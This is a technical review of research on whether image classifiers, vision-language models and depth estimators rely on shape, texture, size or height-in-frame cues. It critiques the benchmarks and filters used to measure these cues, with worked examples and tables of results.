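A generative classifier uses an image generator to decide which label fits a picture best. In 2024, Gavrikov and colleagues reviewed earlier work and described these as the only known models with a shape bias as high as people's. In 2026, *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* also found that generative models had a much stronger shape bias than convolutional networks. Noise may partly explain this, because diffusion-based image generators learn by removing noise from pictures. Gavrikov and colleagues note that adding similar noise during training greatly raises the shape bias of an ordinary ResNet.

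In *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training*, Gowda, Jain and colleagues (2026) used a language model to guide the training of image classifiers and found that the classifiers relied more on shape. They measured this on conflict images made from TinyImageNet, so their results are not comparable with the scores in the table.

### Vision-language models

Gavrikov and colleagues tested vision-language models from 2023 and early 2024, several generations behind current ones, on two tasks. In the first, the model chose from 16 lettered options. In the second, it briefly described the image, and a separate program matched the description to the nearest category. Among models that could do both tasks, shape bias averaged 61.6% on multiple choice and 63.9% on descriptions.

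These averages are close to the roughly 60% scored by CLIP ViT-L/14, the encoder inside many of the VLMs. Gavrikov and colleagues compared 11 VLMs with their encoders and found four statistically significant differences in shape bias, two increases and two decreases. This gives little support for their conclusion that VLMs tend to favour shape more than their encoders do.

InstructBLIP Vicuna-7B had the largest increase in shape bias, 7.4 points. Its encoder alone gave the shape answer on about 58% of images and the texture answer on 29%, while the complete VLM gave them on 53% and 19%. Shape bias rose because texture answers fell more than shape answers did.

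GPT-4V's low cue accuracy, by contrast, is at least partly due to refusals. The model refused to answer on 131 of the 1,280 images in the multiple-choice task, and each refusal counts as matching neither cue.

### Shifting the preference with a prompt

A VLM takes instructions, so an experimenter can ask it to focus on one cue. Gavrikov and colleagues replaced the neutral question "Which option best describes the image?" with a request to identify either the primary shape or the primary texture. They also had a language model write new prompts, gave it the resulting scores and had it write more.

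With a neutral question, InternVL-Chat 1.1 had a shape bias of 68.3%. Other prompts lowered it to as little as 49% or raised it to as much as 72%, while cue accuracy hardly changed. Prompts shifted the model further towards texture than towards shape, perhaps because it already followed shape in most cases. The search for prompts used the test images, so the effect on new images could be smaller.

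People respond to instructions in a similar way. Participants' shape bias fell from 96% to about 70% when Geirhos and colleagues told them to ignore shape. Editing the image changed InternVL-Chat 1.1's shape bias much more than any prompt did. Adding noise, which hides fine texture, raised the bias to 91.7%, and cutting the image into squares and shuffling them lowered it to 6.1%.

On the multiple-choice task, LLaVA-NeXT 7B answered with near-total confidence, whichever cue it followed. The shape and texture answers were its top two choices on only 17.7% of images. Yet asking for the texture changed some of the answers, so the encoder must have passed at least some information about the other cue to the language model.

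Ordinary rewording matters much less. Across five neutral prompts, LLaVA-NeXT 7B's shape bias varied only between 59.2% and 60.2%. The search also worked less well on images that set coarse detail against fine detail, where it shifted each model's preference by about six points at most.

### Whether both cues are recognisable

The conflict test assumes that each image contains a recognisable shape and a recognisable texture. Kim and colleagues checked this with 88 people, who each classified 100 pictures, half by shape and half by texture. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On the conflict images, agreement was 0.73 for shape but only 0.29 for texture.

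This makes the human score of 96% harder to interpret. People may have followed the shape because they prefer it, or because they often couldn't tell what the texture was. The results from the group told to ignore shape fit both explanations, since people who couldn't identify the texture would also have had little but the shape to go on. ResNet-50 had less trouble identifying textures, as it named the texture category on more than half of the images.

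Style transfer also gives no direct control over how much of each cue remains. Kim and colleagues show one image in which elephant skin hides the shape of a keyboard, and another in which a clock texture completely hides a bear. Neither image fairly tests whether a model relies more on shape or texture.

The list of allowed answers also affects the result. If a network's top choice for a cat-shaped image is "rabbit" and its second is "cat", removing "rabbit" from the list turns a wrong answer into a shape answer. Kim and colleagues averaged the results of many ImageNet-trained convolutional networks on the conflict images. Choosing from all 1,000 classes, the networks got 4% of shapes and 21% of textures right. With the restricted list, they got 20% and 30%. A shape bias calculated from these averages would be 16% with all the classes and 40% with the restricted list.

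### REFINED-BIAS

Kim and colleagues built a replacement called REFINED-BIAS, in which each picture isolates one cue. They chose ten categories that people recognise mainly by shape, such as clock and hourglass, and ten mainly by texture, such as strawberry and brain coral. For each category, they collected 300 source images, mostly from the web, processed them to keep the chosen cue and remove the other, and had people inspect the results. Agreement between human raters was 0.98 for shape and 0.80 for texture, though some of the improvement must come from choosing categories that are easy to recognise.

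A model ranks all 1,000 ImageNet classes for each picture, and the picture's score is 1 divided by the rank of the right class, so the model gets partial credit when the right class isn't ranked first. If the right class comes first for one picture, second for another and hundredth for a third, the average is (1 + 0.5 + 0.01) / 3, or about 0.50. Plain accuracy would be 0.33, because second place and hundredth place would both count as wrong. Kim and colleagues calculate this average separately for shape pictures and texture pictures and report the two averages as sensitivities. They then divide one sensitivity by the sum of both to get a preference.

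ResNet-50's texture preference was 0.77 on the conflict images and 0.49 on the new ones. Kim and colleagues think the lower figure better reflects how the model behaves, but the two tests measure different things. REFINED-BIAS never makes a model choose between cues in one picture, so its "preference" compares the model's sensitivity to each cue. ResNet-50, like the invented farm-animal classifier, could do about equally well on each cue alone and still follow texture when the two conflict. The value of 0.49 could also easily change with a different choice of objects, because the model is recognising the shapes of hourglasses and the textures of strawberries.

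Measuring sensitivity to shape and to texture separately is more useful than measuring only the preference between them. Kim and colleagues tested ResNets whose numerical precision they had cut in steps from 32 bits to 2. As precision fell, the networks got worse at ImageNet, but their shape preference on the conflict images rose. On the new images, sensitivity to both shape and texture fell. Shape preference may have risen simply because the networks answered more at random, and random answers give a shape bias of 50%.

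Similarly, adversarial training, which makes a network resist tiny changes to its input, significantly raised shape preference on the conflict images. On the new images, it had no significant effect on preference and did not increase sensitivity to shape or texture.

Kim and colleagues partly justify their benchmark by showing that it gives the results they expected, such as a higher shape preference in models trained with methods meant to discourage reliance on texture. This is a reasonable check that the benchmark responds to training, but the same results can't also be independent evidence that those methods work as intended.

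### Texture around the object

In the original conflict images, elephant skin covers the background as well as the cat. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* compared these images with versions that have no texture outside the object's outline. The same 86 models showed substantially and consistently higher shape bias on the versions without background texture. The study adjusted shape bias for how well each model recognises shape, so its values differ from those in the table above.

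The increase was about as large as the one from training on stylised images, a common method for making networks favour shape. Some of the apparent preference for texture must therefore depend on how much of the picture the texture covers. An early control experiment by Geirhos and colleagues is consistent with this. When they cut texture pictures to the outlines of objects and placed them on white, the networks showed a weaker texture bias than on images made by style transfer.

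### Visual anagrams

A model can score well on conflict images by recognising local shape, such as an ear or a paw, without using the arrangement of the parts. Visual anagrams test directly whether a model uses that arrangement. Each is a pair of pictures of different animals, made by rearranging the same 16 square pieces.

To make a pair, the team used an image generator that starts with random noise and removes it in steps, guided by a text prompt. At each step, they obtained two corrections. One would make the current picture look more like a wolf, for example, and the other would make it look more like an elephant once its pieces were rearranged. They moved the pieces of the second correction back to their original places, added the two corrections and updated the picture. By the end, the same pieces formed a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in the other. All the prompts asked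 for paintings with a simple black paint texture on a grey background.

The test has 72 pairs covering nine animals. A model gets credit for a pair only if it identifies both pictures, so guessing would succeed on 1 pair in 81. Ignoring texture does not help, because the local texture is the same in both pictures.

The best models came close to human performance. EVA-CLIP G/14 and SigLIP ViT-B/16, both trained on images with text, each got 56 of the 72 pairs right. The self-supervised DINOv2-B/14 got 44, a supervised ViT-B/16 got 17, and ResNet-50 got 12. The supervised ViT-B/16 and the SigLIP model have almost the same ImageNet accuracy, 76.35% and 74.96%, so it would not have revealed the difference between their scores on these pairs.

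A model might succeed by using small features along the seams between pieces. To check this, the team tested BagNets, convolutional networks that combine information only within patches at most 33 pixels across. The BagNets got between one and four pairs right, which suggests that details at the seams are not enough.

The team also restricted which parts of the image DINOv2 could combine. Performance on the anagrams dropped sharply when each patch could draw only on patches one or two steps away, especially if the restriction applied in the middle layers. Restricting each patch to more distant ones barely changed performance. This is good evidence that DINOv2 recognises these pictures by relating parts that are far apart.

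Training on stylised images, adversarial training and keeping only the strongest activations in each layer all increased shape bias substantially, but produced small gains or none on the anagram test. Across the 86 models, shape bias and anagram scores had a correlation of 0.64. The anagram score correlated more strongly with how well a model classified objects against misleading backgrounds (0.76, compared with 0.32 for shape bias).

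A low anagram score is harder to interpret than a high one, because the pictures are generated paintings and a network trained mostly on photographs may fail to recognise a painted wolf however its parts are arranged. Training sets of captioned web images probably contain many more paintings. Testing every model on ordinary paintings of the same nine animals would help to show whether a low score comes from unfamiliarity with paintings or from insensitivity to how the parts are arranged.

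### Using a shape-bias score

A shape bias of 22% means only that, on a particular set of conflict images and with a particular list of allowed answers, the model followed shape in 22% of the cases where it followed either cue, and texture in the other 78%. Anyone quoting the score should also give the share of images on which the model followed neither cue and, for a vision-language model, the prompt.

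Researchers also need the number of correct shape answers to claim that one model recognises shape better than another, and they need a test such as the anagrams to claim that a model recognises an object's overall arrangement. To predict how a model performs without a cue, they need to remove that cue from ordinary photographs.

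## Removing one cue and measuring the loss

Shape, texture and colour share the same pixels in ordinary photographs, so measuring how much a model relies on one of them requires a filter that alters the whole picture. Such filters usually damage other cues too.

Burgert and colleagues filtered out the three cues one at a time and concluded that convolutional networks trained on ImageNet depend mainly on local shape. Two other studies used different filters and found a greater dependence on texture.

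### The filters

Burgert and colleagues chose two filters for each cue.

| Cue | Main filter | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | Patch shuffling cuts the image into a grid of squares and rearranges them at random | Patch rotation turns each square but leaves it in place |
| Texture | Bilateral filtering averages each pixel with nearby pixels of similar colour, which smooths surfaces and keeps strong edges | Gaussian blur averages each pixel with all its neighbours, which softens edges too |
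| Colour | Greyscale conversion | Channel shuffling swaps the red, green and blue values |

The grid size determines which kind of shape the shuffling destroys. The pictures are 224 pixels wide, so a 3×3 grid gives squares about 75 pixels across, large enough to hold a dog's whole head. Burgert and colleagues use this grid to suppress global shape. A 6×6 grid gives squares about 37 pixels across, which cut through many parts such as the head. Burgert and colleagues call this local shape suppression, although it also destroys the overall arrangement.

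Their measure of reliance is relative accuracy:

Relative accuracy = accuracy on filtered pictures / accuracy on the originals

For example, ResNet-50 labelled 95.4% of the original pictures correctly. Its relative accuracy after bilateral filtering was 79.5%, which corresponds to about 75.8% of the filtered pictures:

75.8 / 95.4 = 79.5%

To compare datasets with different numbers of categories, they first subtract the accuracy of guessing from both figures. With 16 categories, guessing gives 6.25%, so the same result becomes (75.8 − 6.25) / (95.4 − 6.25), or 78.0%. The correction matters more for low scores, and a relative accuracy of 27.6% would drop to 22.5%.

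### People and models

The experiment used 50 ImageNet photographs from each of 16 everyday categories. Twenty people saw every photograph once, either unaltered or with one cue suppressed. Each picture appeared only briefly, as in the original conflict test, but participants chose from a list of category names instead of icons, or clicked "not clear". Burgert and colleagues replaced the icons because they were silhouettes, which might have encouraged people to rely on shape.

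The models classified the same pictures under the same five conditions. The table gives relative accuracy.

| | Without global shape | Without local shape | Without texture | Without colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, newer training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ConvNeXtV2 (newer convolutional network) | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
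| EfficientNet (convolutional network) | 87.0% | 24.0% | 89.2% | 98.7% |
| ViT (vision transformer) | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| CLIP with a ViT encoder | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

Fine shuffling did the most damage in every row. The two ResNet-50s have the same architecture, so the difference between their rows shows that much of this weakness depends on training. The vision transformer did about as well as the retrained ResNet-50, so these results give little reason to think transformers are especially good at using shape.

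The newer training may help simply because the network has already seen many artificial straight edges. That training includes blanking out rectangles in pictures and pasting rectangles from one picture into another. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that such similarities between training and test may affect their results.

The scoring rule also widens the gap between models and people. An answer counted as correct only if the model gave the right category a probability above 50%. When Burgert and colleagues accepted the model's top choice instead, the basic ResNet-50's score with local shape removed rose from 28% to 36%. ConvNeXtV2's rose from 65% to 75%, which is almost the same as people's score. The ranking of the cues did not change.

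The choice of photographs probably makes all the losses look smaller. Most were the ones a ResNet-50 had classified most confidently, which are likely to contain several strong cues. Across all 1,000 ImageNet classes, average relative accuracy was 62% after bilateral filtering and 24% after 6×6 shuffling. The ranking was the same in 88% of classes. Among the exceptions, shuffling reduced accuracy unusually little for zebras, corn, spiders' webs and stone walls, and filtering reduced it unusually sharply for alligators and bath towels.

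### How much each filter removes

These losses are comparable only if the filters are about equally strong. Burgert and colleagues checked the strength of their filters with four measurements. For texture, they measured the variation in brightness within small windows and the share of the image's energy in fine detail. For shape, they compared the positions and directions of edges before and after filtering. They scaled each measurement so that an unaltered picture scores 1, then averaged the two texture scores and the two shape scores separately.

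| Filter | Texture left | Shape left |
|---|---|---|
| Bilateral filter | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| Gaussian blur | 0.35 | 0.66 |
| Median filter | 0.36 | 0.51 |
| Box blur | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| 6×6 patch shuffling | 1.00 | 0.18 |
| 6×6 patch rotation | 1.00 | 0.29 |

By these scores, the main experiment compares removing about half the texture with removing about four-fifths of the shape. This imbalance favours the study's conclusion, and Kim and colleagues also object that the study does not fully account for low-level texture cues.

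Stronger smoothing filters remove more texture, but they also erase edges. Box blur leaves 0.19 of the texture and 0.36 of the shape, so a drop in accuracy could come from the loss of either. Burgert and colleagues chose the bilateral filter because it offered the best compromise between removing texture and keeping shape.

Burgert and colleagues' alternative filters are more closely matched, with Gaussian blur leaving 0.35 of the texture and patch rotation leaving 0.29 of the shape. They report broadly similar patterns across ordinary photographs with these filters, which is good evidence that the bilateral filter's weakness does not explain the whole result. However, patch rotation shares a serious problem with shuffling.

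### False edges

Cutting up a picture creates seams where unrelated pieces meet. Burgert and colleagues cap their texture scores at 1, so if the seams add fine detail, the score stays at 1.00 and the texture appears unchanged.

As a separate control for this, they shuffled a picture, copied a two-pixel-wide strip along every seam, and laid the strips over the original picture. The result has the grid lines of a shuffled image, but everything else is in its proper place.

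| Model | 4×4: lines only | 4×4: shuffled | 8×8: lines only | 8×8: shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, basic training | 80.9% | 54.8% | 54.0% | 6.9% |
| ResNet-50, newer training | 87.0% | 83.7% | 55.4% | 34.4% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 95.7% | 85.9% | 91.1% | 34.7% |

Shuffling hurt every model more than the lines did, so seams do not explain all of the loss, but they can explain much of it. On the 8×8 grid, the retrained ResNet-50 and ConvNeXtV2 scored nearly the same after shuffling, yet the lines alone lowered the ResNet's score by about 45 points and ConvNeXtV2's by only 9. Most of the ResNet's loss therefore came from the lines, and the similar shuffled scores are not evidence that the two networks relied equally on local shape.

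This control is also imperfect in the other direction, because the lines interrupt some of the object's real contours, so part of the damage they do may be a loss of shape. Burgert and colleagues also tested grids of 2×2, 4×4 and 8×8, but not the 6×6 grid from the main experiment.

### Different filters, opposite results

Jiang and colleagues tried to compare filters at equal strength. They described each picture with a fixed set of hand-designed measurements of fine and coarse detail, then found the combinations of these measurements that best separated 16 categories of unaltered pictures. They divided the spread between categories by the spread within them. Their index of damage is the fraction by which a filter lowers this ratio, so a drop from 2.0 to 1.2 gives 1 − 1.2 / 2.0, or 0.4.

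To disrupt shape, they replaced shuffling with grid distortion, which stretches and bends the picture without cutting it. At equal values on the index, all five convolutional networks they tested lost more accuracy under Gaussian blur than under grid distortion, the reverse of Burgert and colleagues' ranking.

The change of shape filter, from patch shuffling to grid distortion, probably matters more than the matching. At one representative setting, Jiang and colleagues' ResNet-50 kept 64% of its accuracy under blur and 72% under grid distortion. The blur is stronger than Burgert and colleagues' bilateral filter. Even so, 64% is more than double the 28% that Burgert and colleagues' ResNet-50 kept after 6×6 shuffling. The networks and scoring differ somewhat, but stronger texture removal seems unlikely to close a gap that wide.

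Oddly, grid distortion destroys more shape than shuffling does, according to the edge measurements. The average of Jiang and colleagues' two values for the shape left is 0.12 after grid distortion and 0.18 after shuffling. The measurements compare edges position by position, so an edge that moves counts as lost even if the object is still easy to recognise. Jiang and colleagues show that sliding a whole picture five pixels sideways sharply lowers the shape scores.

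Their own index also has a weakness. They fitted it, using up to 512 components, to the same 800 unaltered pictures that provide its baseline. With so many components and so few pictures, the categories may look better separated than they are, so almost any alteration could appear to destroy information.

In *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition*, Heinert, Gottwald and colleagues (2025) removed texture with 16,384 small steps of edge-enhancing diffusion, which spreads colour along edges but very little across them. To remove shape, they scattered 32 points over the picture, assigned each pixel to its nearest point and filled each resulting cell with a random piece of the same picture. A ResNet-101, a deeper version of ResNet-50, correctly labelled 98.9% of the originals, 32.6% of the pictures without texture and 84.8% of those without shape.

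These cells are about as large, on average, as the squares in a 6×6 grid, yet the damage was far smaller. Differences in the networks, pictures and scoring may explain part of this. The way the picture is cut also matters: across the models Heinert and colleagues tested, accuracy averaged 69% after they shuffled an 8×8 grid of squares and 34% with diamonds of comparable size. Tilting the cuts by 45 degrees should not halve the amount of shape in the picture, so at least some of the difference must come from side effects of the filter.

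Heinert and colleagues also combine the two accuracies into a shape-bias score, after dividing each by the average for all the models tested. A score above 0.5 means a model is more shape-biased than is typical of that group. CLIP with a ResNet-101 encoder scores 0.537, even though it recognises fewer of the pictures without texture (60.5%) than of those without shape (77.6%). The same model could score differently if it were compared with a different set of models.

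These experiments support a narrower claim than the title of Burgert and colleagues' paper. ResNet-50 still recognises most easy photographs after a good deal of their fine texture is removed, but it performs very badly when they are finely shuffled. Whether it relies more on shape or on texture is still unclear, because the answer depends on the filters used. The most reliable comparisons are between models tested under the same filter, such as the two versions of ResNet-50, and even these need to be checked for seams.

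### Medical and satellite images

Burgert and colleagues also trained ResNet-50 from scratch, using the same basic training, on five medical and five satellite datasets, and compared the results with those for five datasets of ordinary photographs.

The photograph models lost the most accuracy from shuffling and little from bilateral filtering or greyscale conversion. The medical models varied more. Greyscale conversion substantially reduced accuracy on most of the medical datasets, which include stained tissue, blood cells and skin lesions, but not on the chest X-rays, which were already grey. Smoothing moderately reduced accuracy on tissue and blood cells and had little effect on retinas or skin.

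On all five datasets, the satellite models depended less on shape than the photograph models and lost much more accuracy when images were smoothed. They also lost accuracy when colour was removed. The shape and smoothing results fit the satellite categories, since a field or a residential area is largely a repeated pattern and still looks like one after the image is shuffled.

The filters may remove different things in different domains, though. Burgert and colleagues validated them only on ImageNet photographs. In a satellite image, a house may be just a few pixels wide, so a filter that smooths away fur in a dog photograph could smooth away the house. The resulting loss would look like reliance on texture even if the model had recognised the outlines of buildings.

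Both the subject and the training images affect which cues a model relies on. When the satellite models started from a network trained on ImageNet, they lost up to 7% more performance when shape was suppressed and up to 20% less when texture or colour was missing. Some of the preference for shape seems to carry over from the ImageNet photographs.

### Training on separated cues

All the tests so far use pictures unlike any in the model's training set. Mütze (2024) avoided this in *On the Influence of Shape, Texture and Color for Learning Semantic Segmentation* by training separate networks on images that contained only some of the cues. The networks performed semantic segmentation, labeling every pixel with a category such as road or car. The images came from Cityscapes (street scenes), PASCAL Context (varied photographs) and the CARLA driving simulator.

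Neither shape nor texture clearly dominated what the networks could learn, but shape and colour without texture gave surprisingly strong results. Mütze also combined the outputs of the separately trained networks, which lets us see which cue helps most at each place in an image.

This method measures how much useful information a cue offers to a network that has to learn from it. A normally trained network may ignore that information or be unable to use it alone. For example, Heinert and colleagues tested a normally trained segmentation network on Cityscapes, scoring how well its regions overlapped the true ones, where 1 is perfect. Its score fell from 0.80 on the original images to 0.18 without texture. But Mütze's results suggest that texture-free street scenes still contain much of what a network needs if it has trained on them, though the two studies may have removed texture differently.

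A similar experiment could help estimate how much useful information a filter leaves in an image. Suppose a normal classifier gets 28% of shuffled pictures right, and the same architecture gets 70% after training on shuffled pictures. The shuffling must have left enough information to classify at least 70% of the pictures, so much of the original drop in accuracy came from unfamiliarity or from reliance on the cue that shuffling removed. If the retrained network also gets only 30%, the filter has probably destroyed most of the useful information, and the drop is weak evidence about which cues the original classifier used.

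### Cues that persist inside the network

Researchers can also try to remove a cue inside the network, partway through its computation. *Inference Dynamics* (Wang and Lu, 2026) reports that image classifiers keep using cues after this kind of removal. This finding does not undermine the experiments above, because Wang and Lu treat the edited input image as the version without the cue.

The experiments used the Waterbirds pictures and pictures of cars with misleading backgrounds and objects. Each picture had a matching version with the cue removed or replaced, and both went through the same network. One layer at a time, the activations at the cue's location in the original run were replaced with those from the matching run, and the network then finished processing the picture.

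Suppose the score for "waterbird" is 8 with water in the picture and 5 without it. Replacing the activations at an early layer might lower the score to 5.3, which removes 2.7 of the 3 points, or 90% of the water's effect. The same replacement at a late layer might lower the score only to 7.6, which removes 13%, because information about the water has by then spread to other locations, including the bird's.

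Wang and Lu count a cue as locked in once replacement undoes at most 20% of its effect at three layers in a row. This happened for 86–93% of the picture–cue pairs, depending on the network and dataset, and typically began 57–66% of the way through the network.

The finding is less surprising for vision transformers. They often compute their answer from a separate summary token, which collects information from the whole image and which Wang and Lu never replace. In late layers, changing the patches where the water was can have little effect because the summary token already contains information about the water. Even so, the result is a good reason not to conclude that a model ignored a cue just because erasing activations at one location in a late layer changed nothing.

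### Choosing a filter and its strength

1. Decide exactly which property to remove, and look at filtered examples from every category. A filter meant for fur should not erase the eyes.
2. Set the filter's scale by the size of the objects in pixels. Settings validated on ImageNet photographs may not suit satellite images or microscope slides.
3. Measure what the filter does to the other cues as well as the target, using the images in the actual test. Leave the scores uncapped so that added detail shows up.
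4. Try several strengths and plot accuracy against each. A single setting can hide the point at which the object becomes unrecognisable.
5. Use at least two filters with different side effects for each cue, such as shuffling and grid distortion for shape. If the ranking of cues changes between them, report both results.
6. Test the side effects separately. For shuffling, lay the seams over an intact picture.
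7. Before comparing losses for different cues, estimate how much information each filter leaves, for example by testing people or training a network on the filtered pictures.
8. Choose the test pictures without using a model's confidence, and report the original accuracy, the accuracy of guessing and any probability threshold alongside the relative accuracy.

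## Which cues a model uses to judge distance

To find out how a model judges distance, researchers move and resize objects in photographs, or render scenes in which they control the cues. They use these methods because every object has to appear at some height in the frame, so no filter can remove that cue from a photograph. Most of this work compares height in the frame with apparent size. Either cue can give an actual distance, whereas occlusion only shows which of two objects is nearer.

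### Two formulas for distance

The first formula uses size. If an object H metres tall covers h pixels from top to bottom, its distance in metres is:

Z = fH / h

Here f is the camera's focal length in pixels, which sets how large things appear in the image.

The second formula uses the point where the object touches the ground. If the camera is Y metres above flat ground and that point is y pixels below the horizon, the distance is:

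Z = fY / y

For example, take a camera with a focal length of 720 pixels, mounted 1.65 metres above the road. These values are close to those for the KITTI driving recordings. A car 1.5 metres tall covers 54 pixels and touches the road 59.4 pixels below the horizon. The two formulas agree:

720 × 1.5 / 54 = 20 metres

720 × 1.65 / 59.4 = 20 metres

Now suppose someone edits the picture and moves the car up by 20 pixels without resizing it. The size formula still gives 20 metres, but the car now touches the road only 39.4 pixels below the horizon, so the height formula gives:

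720 × 1.65 / 39.4 = 30.2 metres

A model that estimates about 20 metres for the edited picture is following size, and one that estimates about 30 is following height.

Each formula also needs information from outside the object's image. To use size, a model has to recognise the object and assume a typical height for it, and a 10% error in that height becomes a 10% error in distance. To use height in the frame, the model needs the camera's height and the position of the horizon, and the ground has to be flat, but the model doesn't have to recognise the object.

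### Pasted cars

Van Dijk and de Croon relied on this disagreement when they tested MonoDepth. They cut cars out of KITTI pictures and pasted them into others, in spots where a car could plausibly be, such as an empty lane. They then simulated moving each car away in small steps, up to three times its original distance.

In one set of pictures, the car both shrank and moved up towards the horizon, as it would in reality. MonoDepth's estimates stayed close to the correct distance, so the pasting itself had not disrupted them. In another set, the car moved up but kept its size. The estimates still increased with distance, although they were slightly too large and varied more. In the last set, the car shrank but touched the road at the same point, and the estimated distance did not change.

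The slight overestimate is more evidence against the size formula. A car that moves up without shrinking looks too big for its new position, so a model that used size should have underestimated its distance. The wider spread suggests size had some effect on MonoDepth, but not the one the formula predicts.

### Finding the horizon

When a car brakes, its camera tips forward and the whole scene, including the horizon, moves up in the picture. With the camera in the example, a tilt of about 1.6 degrees moves everything up by 20 pixels. A model that finds the horizon in each picture would still place the car ahead at 20 metres, but one that assumes a fixed horizon would place it at 30.

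Van Dijk and de Croon found that MonoDepth only partly adjusts when the horizon shifts in the image. They extended the road surface in its depth map to infinite distance to estimate the horizon, then compared this with the true horizon from laser measurements. The estimated horizon moved 0.60 pixels on average for every pixel the true horizon moved. A full correction would give 1 pixel, and a fixed horizon would give 0.

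This first slope may be too low, because the natural shifts were only about 10 pixels either way and errors in measuring them would lower it. The researchers therefore simulated larger tilts by cropping pictures at different heights, without using the laser data, and found a slope of 0.71. If MonoDepth places cars relative to its own estimated horizon, a 20-pixel shift would leave 5.8 pixels uncorrected, and the car at 20 metres would appear to be about 22 metres away. The estimated distances to real obstacles did change with the simulated tilt. When the researchers rotated pictures sideways, the network also corrected only partly for the rotation.

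### The edge on the ground

The height formula depends on finding where an object meets the ground. When van Dijk and de Croon pasted images of a fridge and a dog onto the road, MonoDepth's depth map showed flat road where the objects were. Adding a dark shadow under each object made the network detect both, although it detected the fridge only up to the gap between its two doors.

Tests with parts of cars gave similar results. Removing the middle of a car made little difference, and the network could fill in almost the whole car from its bottom and side edges alone. Without the bottom edge, it detected the two sides as separate thin objects. It even detected a plain black triangle, at a distance that seemed to depend on the triangle's lowest point. In KITTI, the shadow under a car nearly always forms a strong bottom edge, so a network trained on these pictures has few examples from which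 to learn to detect objects without one.

Colour mattered much less than contrast. MonoDepth's average error was 12.4% of the true distance on the original pictures, and converting them to greyscale raised it only to 13.0%. Painting each object in the flat average colour of its class raised it to 24.4%. Flat but unrealistic colours raised it less, to 19.2%, perhaps because they left more contrast between neighbouring objects.

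### What a fixed camera would teach

KITTI's camera is fixed, so fY, the focal length times the camera's height, hardly changes from picture to picture. In the example it is 720 × 1.65, or 1,188. A network can therefore estimate the distance to a car, a pedestrian or an unfamiliar object by dividing 1,188 by the number of pixels between the horizon and the object's base. To use size instead, it would have to learn a typical height for each kind of object.

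The fixed camera might also explain why the network only partly corrects for tilt. With natural horizon shifts of up to about 10 pixels, a network that treated the horizon as fixed would place a car at 20 metres between 17 and 24 metres. The network can reduce these errors in training by learning some correction, but it has few examples of large tilts to learn from.

This account fits the results, but van Dijk and de Croon tested one network trained on one dataset, so they could not show that the fixed camera was the cause. A small study by Arampatzakis, Pavlidis and colleagues (2023), *Towards Explainability in Monocular Depth Estimation*, gives some evidence that the training images matter. They rendered black cylinders on white backgrounds to isolate relative size. The DenseDepth network did well when trained on NYU, a collection of indoor scenes, but was among the worst models tested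 when trained on KITTI.

The accuracies averaged about 77%, but they are hard to interpret because the researchers stretched and shifted each estimated depth map to fit the true distances as well as possible before scoring it. In a picture with two objects, that adjustment could remove much of the error. Indoor and street scenes also differ in many ways besides the camera, so a better test would train one network on street scenes from a fixed camera and another on the same streets from cameras at varied heights and tilts.

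### Which edges depth networks need

Networks trained on measured depth also seem to rely on particular edges. In *Visualization of Convolutional Neural Networks for Monocular Depth Estimation*, Hu, Zhang and Okatani (2019) trained a second network to hide as much of each picture as possible while keeping the first network's depth estimate close to its estimate for the whole picture. The pixels left visible were presumably useful for judging depth.

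In a street scene, the network that Hu and colleagues used to select pixels for depth estimation kept a guard rail but hid a white line on the road, although both had strong edges. In one room, it kept the faint line where the floor met a bed. Hu and colleagues suggest that depth networks select edges that reveal the layout of a scene, regardless of how strong those edges are. When they instead kept the pixels on the strongest edges, the depth estimates were less accurate.

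The model estimated distance somewhat less accurately from the chosen pixels alone. At the setting used for most of the analysis, which left 36% of the pixels visible in indoor pictures, the typical error rose from 0.56 to 0.76 metres.

In street scenes, the region around the vanishing point, where the edges of the road converge, almost always stayed visible. This region contains the horizon, which a network needs if it uses height in the frame. Another possible reason, which Hu and colleagues point out, is that the networks may have learned to give distant regions more weight, because training penalised errors in metres and distant points tend to have the largest errors.

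The masks also kept the insides of small objects, so Hu and colleagues conjectured that the networks recognise objects and use their size. The masks can't confirm this, because the inside of an object also contains edges, texture and shading. Resizing the objects would test the conjecture directly, as it did for MonoDepth.

### Testing Depth Anything V2 one cue at a time

MonoDepth and the networks that Hu and colleagues tested each learned from one type of scene, while recent estimators such as Depth Anything V2 learn from a much wider range of images. Liu, Kotseruba and Tsotsos tested the smallest version of Depth Anything V2 and 12 VLMs in *Disentangling Pictorial Cue Understanding from Language Bias in VLMs* (2026). Their dataset, O3-D, covers nine depth cues.

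Each rendered scene contains five copies of an object, such as a toy or a teapot. One copy, the target, is either larger and farther away than the others or smaller and nearer. From a low camera at the right distance, all five appear the same size and at the same height, so the picture doesn't show which is nearer.

The researchers then add a cue. Raising the camera adds height in the frame, moving it sideways makes one object partly hide another, and moving the target along the line of sight changes its apparent size. They can also add cast shadows, surface texture, haze or focus blur. For familiar size, they use pairs of similarly shaped objects that normally differ in size, such as a pitcher and a mug. They can't isolate linear perspective, because the ground lines that create it are visible only from a raised camera, which also adds height in the frame.

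The VLMs had to classify the marked target as nearer or farther than the other objects. Depth Anything V2 doesn't answer questions, so the researchers compared the median depth it predicted for the target with the median depth it predicted for the others. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Cue present | Depth Anything V2 Small | Average of 12 VLMs | GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height in the frame | 99% | 54% | 72% |
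| Relative size | 91% | 54% | 63% |
| Familiar size | 59% | 50% | 48% |
| Haze | 58% | 49% | 47% |
| Focus blur | 56% | 49% | 48% |
| Texture gradient | 54% | 49% | 48% |
| Light and shadow | 51% | 49% | 49% |
| Occlusion | 47% | 49% | 49% |

Unlike MonoDepth, Depth Anything V2 clearly responds to size. However, the pasted cars tested which cue MonoDepth used when cues conflicted, while O3-D comes closer to testing sensitivity to a single cue. Depth Anything V2 might still judge a car's distance by its height in the image if someone moved the car up without shrinking it.

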